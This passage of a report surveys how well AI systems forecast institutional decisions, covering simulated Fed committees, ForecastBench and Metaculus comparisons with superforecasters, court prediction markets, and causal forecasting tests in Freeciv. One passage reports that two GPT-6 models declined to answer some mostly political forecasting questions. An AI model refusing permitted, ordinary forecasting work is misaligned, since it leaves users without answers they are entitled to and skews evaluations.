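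That doesn't prove leakage. The simulation doesn't round its answers to the nearest quarter point, so it tends to be a few basis points off when the Fed holds, which happens often in calm periods. It also got the direction right only 79% of the time from 2015 to 2019, well before the cutoff. In the 23 meetings since September 2023 it got 18 right, only one more than always guessing "hold" would have. Those meetings are too few to show whether it did worse because it could no longer recall the outcomes or by chance, but they are the best guide to how it would do on new decisions.

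### Experiments on the simulated committee

Kazinnik and Sinclair also used the simulation to estimate what would change the Fed's decisions. The backtest didn't check these causal forecasts, which estimate effects on simulated members rather than on real officials.

The first experiment simulated a president who wanted the July 2026 meeting to set a rate of 2.625%, 100 basis points below the existing one. In one version, only the chair received the demand, and the program moved the chair's proposal some or all of the way towards it. The result hardly changed. Even when the chair proposed exactly what the president wanted, the final rate was 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without pressure. Whenever the program moved the proposal, at least eight of the other 11 members voted against it.

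Much of this follows from the program's rules on when members dissent and what happens if most of them do. Real members, who seldom dissent, might be slower to revolt against a chair. The chair also had more success when the president demanded a rise of 100 basis points. The committee adopted 20–25% of the altered proposals in that case, because inflation was high and the members' own views were closer to the president's demand.

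In the other version, every member knew about the president's demand. The message contained no new economic information, yet the final rate was 9.7 basis points lower than when only the chair knew, about a tenth of the cut the president had asked for. A public demand for a rise raised the rate by 11.5 basis points. Different wordings of the message gave similar results. When the program did not change the chair's proposal, the effect was only 2.6 basis points, so most of the effect appeared when the president was also pressing the chair.

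Kazinnik and Sinclair suggest that the public demand gives members a shared point to converge on. Alternatively, GPT-4o may simply drift towards a number in its prompt, which would explain why demands for higher and lower rates worked about equally well. Real officials might ignore the demand, or even move the other way to prove their independence. The closest historical case is President Richard Nixon's pressure on Fed chair Arthur Burns before the 1972 election. The Fed did ease policy, but it is unclear from the record whether Burns acted from conviction or under coercion.

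In another experiment, Kazinnik and Sinclair gave three simulated versions of the committee the same bad economic news, with unemployment rising to 5.4% while inflation stayed above 3%. The version with the actual 2026 members cut the rate by 66 basis points by the end of the year. The committee raised the rate by 43 basis points when well-known hawks replaced four of its twelve members, and cut it by 124 when four doves replaced them instead. The hawkish and dovish committees therefore finished about 168 basis points apart.

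By contrast, replacing Jerome Powell with Warsh as chair changed the rate by only about two basis points. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that appointments to the committee matter far more than who leads it. But their comparison exaggerates the difference, because the effect of new members built up over four meetings, while the effect of a new chair is an average per meeting. Four new members also bring more votes than one new chair.

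The result for the chair also depends on how the researchers wrote the persona. In an earlier draft, the simulated Warsh joined the doves in supporting rate cuts. With a fuller profile, its preferred rate was 3.64%, close to the middle of the committee, and Kazinnik and Sinclair now attribute the earlier behaviour to the thinner profile. A lobbyist using such a simulation to choose whom to approach could get a different answer after adding a few paragraphs of biography to a profile.

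Holm-Hadulla raised two more problems with the design. The simulated members all read the same information and differ only in their personas, whereas real policymakers get their news from different sources and so can form different beliefs about the economy. The program also treats the decision as a choice of one number, but a real committee also decides what to say about future rates, and sometimes has to choose how large a step to take or whether to buy bonds.

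The second problem matters because the mathematical vote relies on a median option. Suppose a committee of three can cut now, hold and hint at a later cut, or hold and say nothing. A dove prefers them in that order. A moderate prefers hinting, then saying nothing, then cutting. A third member, who hates making promises, prefers saying nothing, then cutting, then hinting. Cutting beats hinting, hinting beats saying nothing, and saying nothing beats cutting, each by two votes to one. There is no median option, so the result depends on the order in which the chair puts the options to a vote. A simulation that includes only the rate leaves out this source of the chair's power.

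### Smaller simulations

In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) report a slightly higher accuracy of 93.75%, or 15 correct decisions out of 16. With a sample this small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. Their system also runs on GPT-4o. Its three simulated members each represent a type of official rather than a named person. One agent reads the odds implied by futures prices, another writes three policy options, and the members discuss the options and vote.

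The test covered the 16 scheduled meetings of 2023 and 2024, when always guessing "hold" would have been right nine times. The version of the system that made its agents reason in very short notes got 15 decisions right (93.75%). It predicted the direction correctly every time, and its one mistake was a quarter-point error in the size of a move. The basic version got 14 right, only one fewer.

Hou and colleagues gave the system the market's odds but didn't report how well those odds alone predicted the decisions, so it is unclear whether the simulated discussion added anything. They instead compared the system with a simple regression, which got only 31% right, well below always guessing "hold". Six of the 16 meetings, including all four at which the Fed raised rates, took place before GPT-4o's training cutoff. Hou and colleagues argue that having the agents reason from current data reduces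 the risk that GPT-4o was recalling outcomes from its training data, but they didn't compare results before and after the cutoff.

An earlier simulation, MiniFed, correctly predicted the decisions at six of the eight meetings in 2018. FedSight AI predicted all eight, but GPT-4o could have learned those outcomes in training.

Takano and colleagues used a larger sample of 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025. To make the test harder, they left out long runs of the same decision and chose 15 rises, 30 holds and 15 cuts, so always guessing "hold" would score only 50%. Their system has two hawkish, two dovish and three neutral agents. Each receives the Beige Book, recent unemployment and inflation figures, and the last two decisions, but no market odds. The agents then see each other's predictions and can change their own. If they still disagree after the last round, the system uses the most common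 prediction.

This debate predicted the Fed's decisions more accurately than standard language-model methods. That seems to conflict with Kazinnik and Sinclair's finding that discussion adds nothing, but they compared discussion with a simple combination of the same opinions. Some of the debate's gain may have come from asking several agents and taking the most common answer, which can improve accuracy even if the agents never debate.

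A forecast made without market prices can be useful even if it is less accurate, because it is independent of what traders think. Fernandez Fuertes (2025) used a group of language-model agents to estimate the odds of different outcomes at 272 Fed meetings from the Fed's own public documents, released weeks before each decision. The aim was to measure how far each decision departed from what an informed reader could have expected. Economists need this measure to study the effects of surprise rate changes.

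### Against the market and superforecasters

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system with market prices and with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes the results. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison. The test began with the November 2024 meeting, so it covered at most 14 scheduled interest-rate decisions. It included controls to keep the model from using knowledge of the outcomes.

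The AI system did about as well as the market, and its written explanations suggest that this was because it relied on market odds. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and a tool that calculates odds from futures prices among its starting points. AI systems often stay close to market prices when forecasting other events too. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet tell when the market was wrong. A user who already had the market's odds would have learned little from its forecasts.

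The superforecasters did better than the market in September 2025. They gave a Fed rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's odds were in the low 90s and the AI system's fell below 90% for a time, and the Fed did cut. One such success improves a forecaster's score very little, since a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with zero for the superforecasters. If the Fed had held rates, their forecast would have had the worst possible score, 1.

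Superforecasters' longer record is better evidence. The Financial Times found that they beat futures prices on Fed decisions in 2023 and 2024 and were still ahead in 2025, according to Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market*. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market* reports that they were 30% more accurate on average over 2024 and 2025. People, at least, therefore have room to improve on the market's odds.

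The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows where that improvement can come from. Futures prices moved sharply, implying much higher odds that the Fed would stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Fed had given no sign of stopping, and they were right. An AI system that took its odds from futures prices would probably have repeated the traders' mistake.

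## Do AI forecasters match experts and prediction markets?

The best AI systems now forecast world events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, at least on the questions researchers use to compare them. Many test questions come with a market price, so it is less clear how well AI systems would forecast a decision that nobody bets on. Published results also rarely give separate scores for questions about courts, legislatures or agencies.

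These general tests include newer models than most studies of institutions, which often used models from 2024 or earlier.

Some early claims that AI had caught up with people relied on questions whose outcomes were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes a language model that narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 such questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 (lower is better). The model won only after researchers statistically adjusted its probabilities, which they didn't do for the crowd's, and an informal check on other questions didn't reproduce the result. Information about the outcomes may also have leaked to the model. Two live tests, ForecastBench and Metaculus's own tournaments, avoid most such leakage by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

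### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that a program generates half of them, the "dataset questions", from databases of prices, conflicts and other records. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

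The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so comparing their raw Brier scores would be unfair to whoever had the harder ones. For market questions, ForecastBench therefore subtracts the market's Brier score on the same questions from each forecaster's score. The superforecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions now have answers. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that their median forecast scored 0.083 on those questions and the market scored 0.100. An AI system that beat the market by the same 0.017 on other questions would get the same adjusted score.

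In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead overall, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. It seems to have done so a few months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

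If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one between them would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. So the test did not detect a difference in accuracy, but one may still exist. The institute warns that its comparison extrapolates from the 2024 forecasts and becomes less reliable as they age.

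Good Judgment objects that the human score stays fixed while AI systems keep improving. This is a serious problem, partly because human forecasters now use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from a GPT-4 model improved accuracy by 24–28%. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in. The human score is the median of 39 people's forecasts, so it has some of the benefit of a team, but not of discussion or later news.

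Good Judgment also considers the questions too simple. Its examples include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Neither question is much like predicting how a regulator will treat a new kind of product, although a question that is easy to check in a database can still be hard to predict.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would answer the complaint about the frozen baseline. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published on 19 November after Alexander talked to people at the institute, still cited the July post as its evidence for parity on ForecastBench.

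### Copying the market price

ForecastBench's market questions include the market's price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. A model can score well by repeating that price, which reflects the traders' research. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts nearly matched the prices it saw, with a correlation of 0.994 (the maximum is 1), and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The AI system that the Financial Times tested on Fed decisions also relied heavily on market odds.

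Dominus calculated the score that pure copying would get. ForecastBench now reports results on the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
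| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the test models did barely better than always answering 50%. Seeing the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they would have done even better by just repeating it. These models had no access to news, so a model with a search engine could probably do better than 51.5.

Cassi's system scored too high to have only copied market prices. The superforecasters saw market prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." In April, the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Their forecasts haven't changed since 2024, so their later fall to 75.6 doesn't mean they got worse. The index shifts with the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, so scores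 from different months aren't comparable.

It is uncertain whether any forecaster on ForecastBench can beat the market. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did clearly worse than the market, while none did clearly better after a correction for running so many tests. The standard was demanding because it used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is newer than the price in the prompts. Without the correction, Cassi's lead over the market would look significant (p = 0.004). Dominus thinks it is fair to leave out the correction for Cassi because the institute had named the system in advance. But the institute named Cassi because of its high score, presumably on much of the same data, so luck could still explain much of the result.

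Leaving the price out of the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. Bastani and colleagues point out that an AI agent with search may find the market by itself.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, compete with AI bots that can't see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026, it gave 297 questions to 173 bots and 99 of those questions to the Pros. It picked the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't get, then compared their combined forecasts with the Pros' combined forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, it combined each team's forecasts by taking the median.

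The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a bot team that scores −20 has given the actual outcome about 49% where the Pros gave it 60%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score in each season:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
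|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result, which Metaculus published on 1 December 2026, is far too close to separate skill from luck (p = 0.935). It also partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about superforecasters working alone, because the Pros work more like a team. In the April–June 2025 Metaculus tournament, for example, they could see and discuss each other's forecasts.

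The spring results by question type are less encouraging for forecasting institutions. The bots led by 3.5 points on the 21 questions that asked for a number, but trailed by 2.5 on the 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on the nine multiple-choice ones. Most institutional decisions are a choice between a few options. However, the samples are small, so the differences may not last.

It also takes a good bot to match the Pros. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points, and four of the ten Pros each beat every bot. The best bots are mostly specialised systems that run many searches and combine several models. Alexander estimates that general chatbots are about six months behind these systems.

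In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but the trend has since led him to withdraw that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). By late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, a separate contest open to people and bots. De Neufville now works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, but he also warns that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

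### What traders learned in the tariff case

Prediction markets have only recently begun to cover court cases on a large scale. In 2006 the legal scholar Miriam Cherry and her co-author Robert Rogers proposed a market on Supreme Court decisions, but nobody built it. FantasySCOTUS, a game in which players predict the Court's decisions, isn't a market because the players don't trade with each other. Polymarket and Kalshi now offer dozens of legal markets. People bet more than $10 million on one case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

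The case was about whether an emergency-powers law let President Donald Trump impose tariffs across most of the economy. Both markets opened on 2 September 2025. Until the end of October, the government's chances on Polymarket stayed between about 40% and 50%, and they hardly moved when either side filed its main brief. Traders may have expected the arguments in the briefs, or may not have read them.

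The oral argument on 5 November had a much larger effect. The government's chances stood at about 40% that morning and fell as low as 18% while its lawyer, who spoke first, was still arguing. They settled at about 25%. In early 2026 they rose to the mid-30s as the wait for a ruling continued, then fell again. In February the Court ruled that the law didn't authorise the tariffs.

A 40% forecast for the government would have had a Brier score of 0.16, and a 25% forecast would have scored about 0.06, so traders who waited for the hearing made a better forecast. One case can't show whether 25% was the right probability, since a government with a one-in-four chance usually loses. The fall in price, like the Experience Model's gain from transcripts, also can't show whether the argument changed any justice's mind or only revealed what the justices already thought.

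A fair comparison between an AI model and a market would give both the same information on the same day. Suppose a model had made its forecast the day after the hearing, using a ten-day-old market price, as on ForecastBench. If it had copied that price, it would have given the government at least a 40% chance, when traders had already cut it to about 25%. A model that read the transcript could have beaten the old price without having better judgment than the traders.

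Courts also don't always give the clear yes or no that a market needs. For example, a market on whether the defendant in *Chatrie* would "win" would have needed a rule for what happened if the Court sent the case back to a lower court, and its price would have depended partly on the wording of that rule.

### Legal and political questions

Metaculus covers law and politics but doesn't report separate scores for them. *Prediction Arena* (2026), which let AI models trade on Kalshi, does report political markets separately. The models generally won fewer than half of their bets on those markets, but they were older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The share of winning bets is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a trader who buys contracts at 20 cents, each paying $1 if an event happens, makes money even if only 30% of them pay out.

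AI companies' rules can also leave gaps in the results. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer some questions, mostly political ones. The researchers scored each model only on the questions it answered, so these two models' scores may not reflect how well they predict politics.

The closest look at political questions is Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), which compared forecasts about threats to US democracy from political scientists, the Metaculus crowd and three AI systems. For events in 2027–2028, the typical AI forecast had a correlation of 0.88 with the crowd's. The correlation fell to 0.65 for the kinds of event that hadn't already happened in 2025–2026. The crowd gave a 45% chance that the president or another official would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order.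 The AI systems, and the political scientists after a correction for their usual pessimism, gave between 11% and 24%. It is too early to tell which forecasts are more accurate.

The AI systems found facts that the crowd had missed. One question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026. The crowd gave this a 7% chance, but two of the AI systems gave it at least 99% because Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had already filed to run for Congress. Metaculus then accepted that the event had happened.

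The same two systems also read too much into some evidence. Preseen gave a 98% chance, and FutureSearch 61%, that a state would no longer have its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the crowd gave 3%. Bright Line Watch reviewed the evidence the systems cited and found it wasn't enough to settle the question. A company could make the same mistake about a regulator if it relied on a confident forecast without checking whether the documents support it.

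### Decisions that nobody bets on

There will probably never be a prediction market on whether a state board will license a waste-treatment plant, so a forecaster could not copy a market price or use one to catch a large error. ForecastBench's market questions are a poor guide to forecasting such a decision because about half of them have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Traders are already nearly certain of those outcomes, whereas a company usually wants a forecast because the outcome is in doubt.

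Less information may also be available about some decisions. The Supreme Court's cases come with public briefs, transcripts and plenty of press coverage, but a licensing board may publish little more than an agenda. This could make forecasts less accurate. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* compared eight models with Polymarket on 54 questions. When the models could search, six came within three points of the market on the Brier Index. Without search, all eight did worse than the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. Models that read more pages per question also tended to gain more from searching.

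However, AI may have a larger advantage over people on obscure decisions, because few experts would spend much time on them. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of a person's research and analysis in half an hour. Preseen's system has read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files to answer a single question, and it could presumably read a board's old decisions too. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, while the top bot makers in a Metaculus survey spent about $1.40 per question. An applicant might find an AI forecast useful even if it were less accurate than a good market's. But none of these scores measure how well an AI system predicts the effect of an action.

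The best direct evidence on decisions without a prediction market comes from ordinary lawsuits. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* tested whether a model could predict if a plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The test cases were newer than the model's training data, and the model was given only documents that the parties or the court had filed before the outcome. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting the most common outcome. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95–97% of the time. Its other forecasts must therefore have been right less than about 60% of the time, so it would help a litigant with a one-sided case much more than one with a close case.

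## When does predicting a decision help someone change it?

Predicting a decision helps someone change it only if they can choose between actions and tell which is most likely to work. AI systems have generally been worse at comparing actions this way than at simply forecasting what will happen. In controlled tests, they often predict correctly whether an action will help or hurt, but badly misjudge the size of the effect. They have done better at predicting the results of economics experiments.

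### The arithmetic of influence

What a party gains from a forecast is

gain = true chance of success with the chosen option − true chance with the default

The default is what the party would have done without the forecast. A party with only one option gains nothing from a forecast, however accurate it is.

Suppose a company can sue in any of three courts, where its true chances of winning are 40%, 50% and 60%. Without a forecast, it would sue in the 50% court because that one is nearest. A perfect forecaster would send it to the 60% court, a gain of 10 percentage points. A less reliable forecaster might pick the best court half the time, the middle one 30% of the time and the worst one 20% of the time. The company's chance of winning is then

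0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 53%

This forecaster picks the best court more often than chance would, but its mistakes cancel much of the benefit, so the company gains only three points.

The company needs a forecaster who can rank the courts by its chances in each. It would still choose the right court if the forecaster overestimated those chances by 20 points everywhere. A forecast of 50% for all three would be right on average but wouldn't help the company choose.

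Even a small increase in the chance of winning can be worth paying for. On a €1 million claim, an increase of three percentage points is worth €30,000 on average. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecast that took five minutes and cost $8.

On a committee, the gain also depends on whose vote changes. If members don't influence each other, then

change in the outcome = P(the other members split evenly) × change in this member's chance of voting yes

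Suppose four of nine members will certainly vote yes, four will certainly vote no, and the ninth has a 50% chance of voting yes. The ninth member's vote decides the outcome, so raising that member's chance of voting yes to 60% raises the proposal's chance of passing by 10 points. A lobbyist who puts the same effort into a randomly chosen member has a one-in-nine chance of picking the right one, so the average gain is about one point if the other eight won't change their votes.

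The advantage is smaller if committed members can be swayed slightly. Raising one opponent's chance of voting yes from zero to 10% would raise the proposal's chance of passing by five percentage points, because the other eight members would split evenly half the time.

A plan to change a decision can also fail because the prediction was wrong about one vote. Before *Chatrie* was decided, two of the three legal AI platforms predicted that the government would lose 5–4, so it would have needed to win over one more justice. It lost 6–3, which meant it needed two.

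### Four routes from a forecast to influence

A party can try to choose who decides, choose when they decide, fit its argument to them, or concentrate on the pivotal member.

A party can use forecasts alone to choose who decides its case. It needs to predict how each available court or agency would rule on the case, then pick the most favourable. But comparing their past win rates isn't enough. If lawyers tend to take their strongest claims to one court, plaintiffs will win more often there even if its judges are no more generous, and a company with a weak claim would gain nothing by following them. Comparisons between judges are more reliable where a court assigns cases at random, because each judge then gets a similar mix, but random assignment also stops the company from choosing its judge.

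Timing works much the same way. The company that wants a licence for a waste-treatment plant might apply before a friendly board member retires, or wait until a hostile one does. It needs a plain forecast for each date, including who will be on the board by then. If the board would treat a delay as a sign that something is wrong with the plant, the company also needs to know how waiting itself would affect the decision.

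A party that wants to fit its argument to the decision-maker needs a causal forecast, which predicts what would happen if the party argued differently. Clues that predict the outcome may be useless for this. For example, Supreme Court justices tend to ask the losing side more questions, but a lawyer who found a way to get fewer questions wouldn't win more cases as a result.

A lobbyist who wants to target the pivotal member needs a plain forecast of the votes to identify who that member is likely to be, and a causal forecast to estimate what would change that member's vote. High accuracy in predicting votes may not help much with either task. In Congress, most of that accuracy comes from predicting the votes of loyal party members, who are usually the hardest to persuade.

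A forecast of 50% can also mean either that the member is undecided or that the member has already decided and the forecaster doesn't know which way. Lobbying could work in the first case but would probably be wasted in the second.

### Conditional questions and confounding

Conditional forecasts come closer than plain forecasts to what a lobbyist needs, but AI models did significantly worse on them in a Forecasting Research Institute test in about late 2025, according to Alexander. The models didn't seem to fully understand the conditional questions. Experts Alexander interviewed in 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute is preparing a new test.

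An older study found a related weakness. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, asked models for the chance that two events would both happen, that neither would, or that only one would. A forecaster who can answer these questions can also work out a conditional forecast, since

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Adding these combined questions to the test widened the gap in Brier score between superforecasters and the best model from 0.026 to 0.054. The superforecasters hadn't answered the combined questions, so the researchers calculated answers for them by treating the two events as independent. This probably made the superforecasters look less accurate than they would have been. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap is out of date.

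Telling a model to reason about conditions doesn't necessarily help either. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a prompt written by superforecasters to make models work through conditional odds made the models' forecasts less accurate.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what an action would do. In the example of the safety studies that the licensing board never reads, the quality of the plant is a confounder, which means it affects both the condition and the outcome.

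A forecaster can deal with a confounder by making a separate forecast for each of its values. Once the forecaster separates sound plants from weak ones, applicants within each group have the same chance of a licence whether or not they send in a study.

Real cases have many possible confounders. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast separately but feasible for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company already does something like this, but no study has measured how well it works. The method also depends on choosing the right facts. If a company redesigns its plant and the forecaster makes separate forecasts for plants that passed inspection and plants that failed, the redesign may appear to have no effect, because its benefit came from helping the plant pass.

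Companies are selling causal forecasts anyway. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to one tool for events outside their control and another for their own choices, such as which supplier to use. The second tool forecasts what would happen if the customer made each choice. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests asking an AI system the causal question directly, but the experts Alexander interviewed weren't enthusiastic about this. The right question may still get a bad answer, and the customer can't check it afterwards because only one of the options happens. The estimates of how presidential pressure would affect the Fed have the same problem.

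### Rerunning a game with one change

In a computer game, researchers can see what would have happened otherwise by saving the game, changing one thing, and playing on from the same point. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim* with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which rival civilizations expand, trade and fight. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and predicted what would happen later. In some tests, the researchers gave one civilization 500 extra gold or switched its government to a republic, and told the models about the change.

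Across nine models, forecasts that took the change into account were closer to the truth than forecasts that ignored it, but never by more than 0.062. They could still be inaccurate. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts after the switch to a republic had a Brier score of 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its score in the ordinary game was 0.169. Adding a condition that changed nothing barely changed that score (0.165), so the wording of the question wasn't the problem. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, and the tests covered only two kinds of change.

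Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test with 11 newer models and 475 Freeciv worlds. They made 11 kinds of change, such as altering a civilization's treasury or its attitude to a rival. For each real change, they also made a placebo change that should have had little or no effect. They then compared the effect each model predicted with the difference between the changed and unchanged games. Their score for the size of an effect is

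score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the true effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities and the model predicts 25, the error is 15 and the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5, which is worse than predicting no effect.

| Forecaster | Plain forecasts | Direction of effect | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
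| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a game manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

A model scores zero on plain forecasts if it does no better than extending past trends, and zero on direction (whether a change would raise or lower a quantity) if it does no better than chance. GLM-5.3 made the best plain forecasts of the 11 models but was only slightly better than chance on direction. Most models beat chance on direction, but in the main test all 11 scored below zero on the size of the effect.

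The models mostly overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much for the placebo changes as for the real ones. A lobbyist who relied on such a model might pay for a campaign that does nothing, because the model predicts an effect for almost anything.

GPT-5.6 Sol improved from −0.60 to 0.13 when the researchers gave it tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from hundreds of other games. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from not knowing how the particular system works. A licensing board has no such manual, but its rules and past decisions might partly substitute for one.

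Li, Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models gave useful advice. A weaker model played the game, and four models suggested changes to its plans. Compared with letting the player revise its own plans, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised its score by 1.40 and 1.28 points, while advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, even though Kimi K3 made better plain forecasts than either. The researchers conclude that useful advice depends more on causal skill and working out what rivals want than on plain forecasting. The results for Claude Opus 5 fit that conclusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most useful advice despite scoring lower overall than Kimi K3 on predicting the effects of changes. With only four advisers, the test can't show which skill matters most.

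### Evidence from real experiments

AI systems have done better with real experiments in economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to predict 889 effects from 39 papers on experiments that researchers had registered in advance. The results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Half of the best model's errors were smaller than 0.054 standard deviations, or about five points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. That model did much better than always predicting no effect, a baseline that the models in the Freeciv test failed to beat.

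The two results may differ because economists have published many similar experiments, so a model can learn what usually happens when, for example, a programme gives poor families cash, while few researchers have run experiments on what changes a regulator's vote. An experiment also measures an average over many people, whereas a lobbyist may need to know how one board member will react. Vivalt's result is therefore more relevant to mass campaigns, such as sending letters to thousands of voters, than to persuading a pivotal board member. Still, it shows that language models can make useful causal forecasts when they have enough relevant evidence.

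### Opponents and institutions respond

The computer-controlled players in Freeciv follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that forecasting skill in the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt. In a real dispute, the other side can make forecasts too. If one lobbyist raises the ninth member's support from 50% to 60% and a rival brings it back to 50%, both have spent money without changing the member's support overall.

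In prediction markets, for example, competition can reduce a forecaster's advantage. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a founder who said his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat this, because the system had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were now competing with him.

Competition won't always cancel the advantage. The waste company may have an AI forecaster while the people living near the site have none. An opponent's forecast can even help the party that moved first. If a defendant sees that the plaintiff has chosen a court where the plaintiff's chance of winning is 60% instead of 50%, the defendant should be willing to pay more to settle. On a €100,000 claim, the higher chance is worth about €10,000, which the plaintiff can collect without a trial.

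Institutions can also respond. If a court system assigned the company's lawsuit at random to one of the three courts in the earlier example, the company would have a 50% chance of winning, and knowing which court was best would no longer help it.

A decision-maker can also stop rewarding something that everyone has learned to do. Suppose the licensing board has favoured applicants who promise extra groundwater checks, because in the past only careful companies offered them. An AI model detects this pattern and recommends the promise to every applicant. Once they all make it, the board can no longer use it to identify careful companies and has good reason to ignore it. Companies that made the promise early may already have their licences, but a model trained on the old files will keep recommending it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which a model's predictions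 change people's behaviour and so change the data that developers use to train the next version.

### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

A performative prediction is one that influences what it predicts. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues set out a mathematical theory of performative prediction in 2020. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) explains that using a predictive model can itself be an intervention. For example, traders move share prices by acting on forecasts of them. Sometimes the influence is intended, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it.

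Suppose supporters of a bill work harder when it looks likely to pass, so that its true chance is 30% plus half the published forecast. A forecast of 50% makes the true chance 55%. If the forecaster learns from this and publishes 55% for the next such bill, its chance becomes 57.5%. The forecasts keep rising towards 60%, where they match the results. In the 2020 theory, a model is stable when it is the best fit to the data that its own predictions produce.

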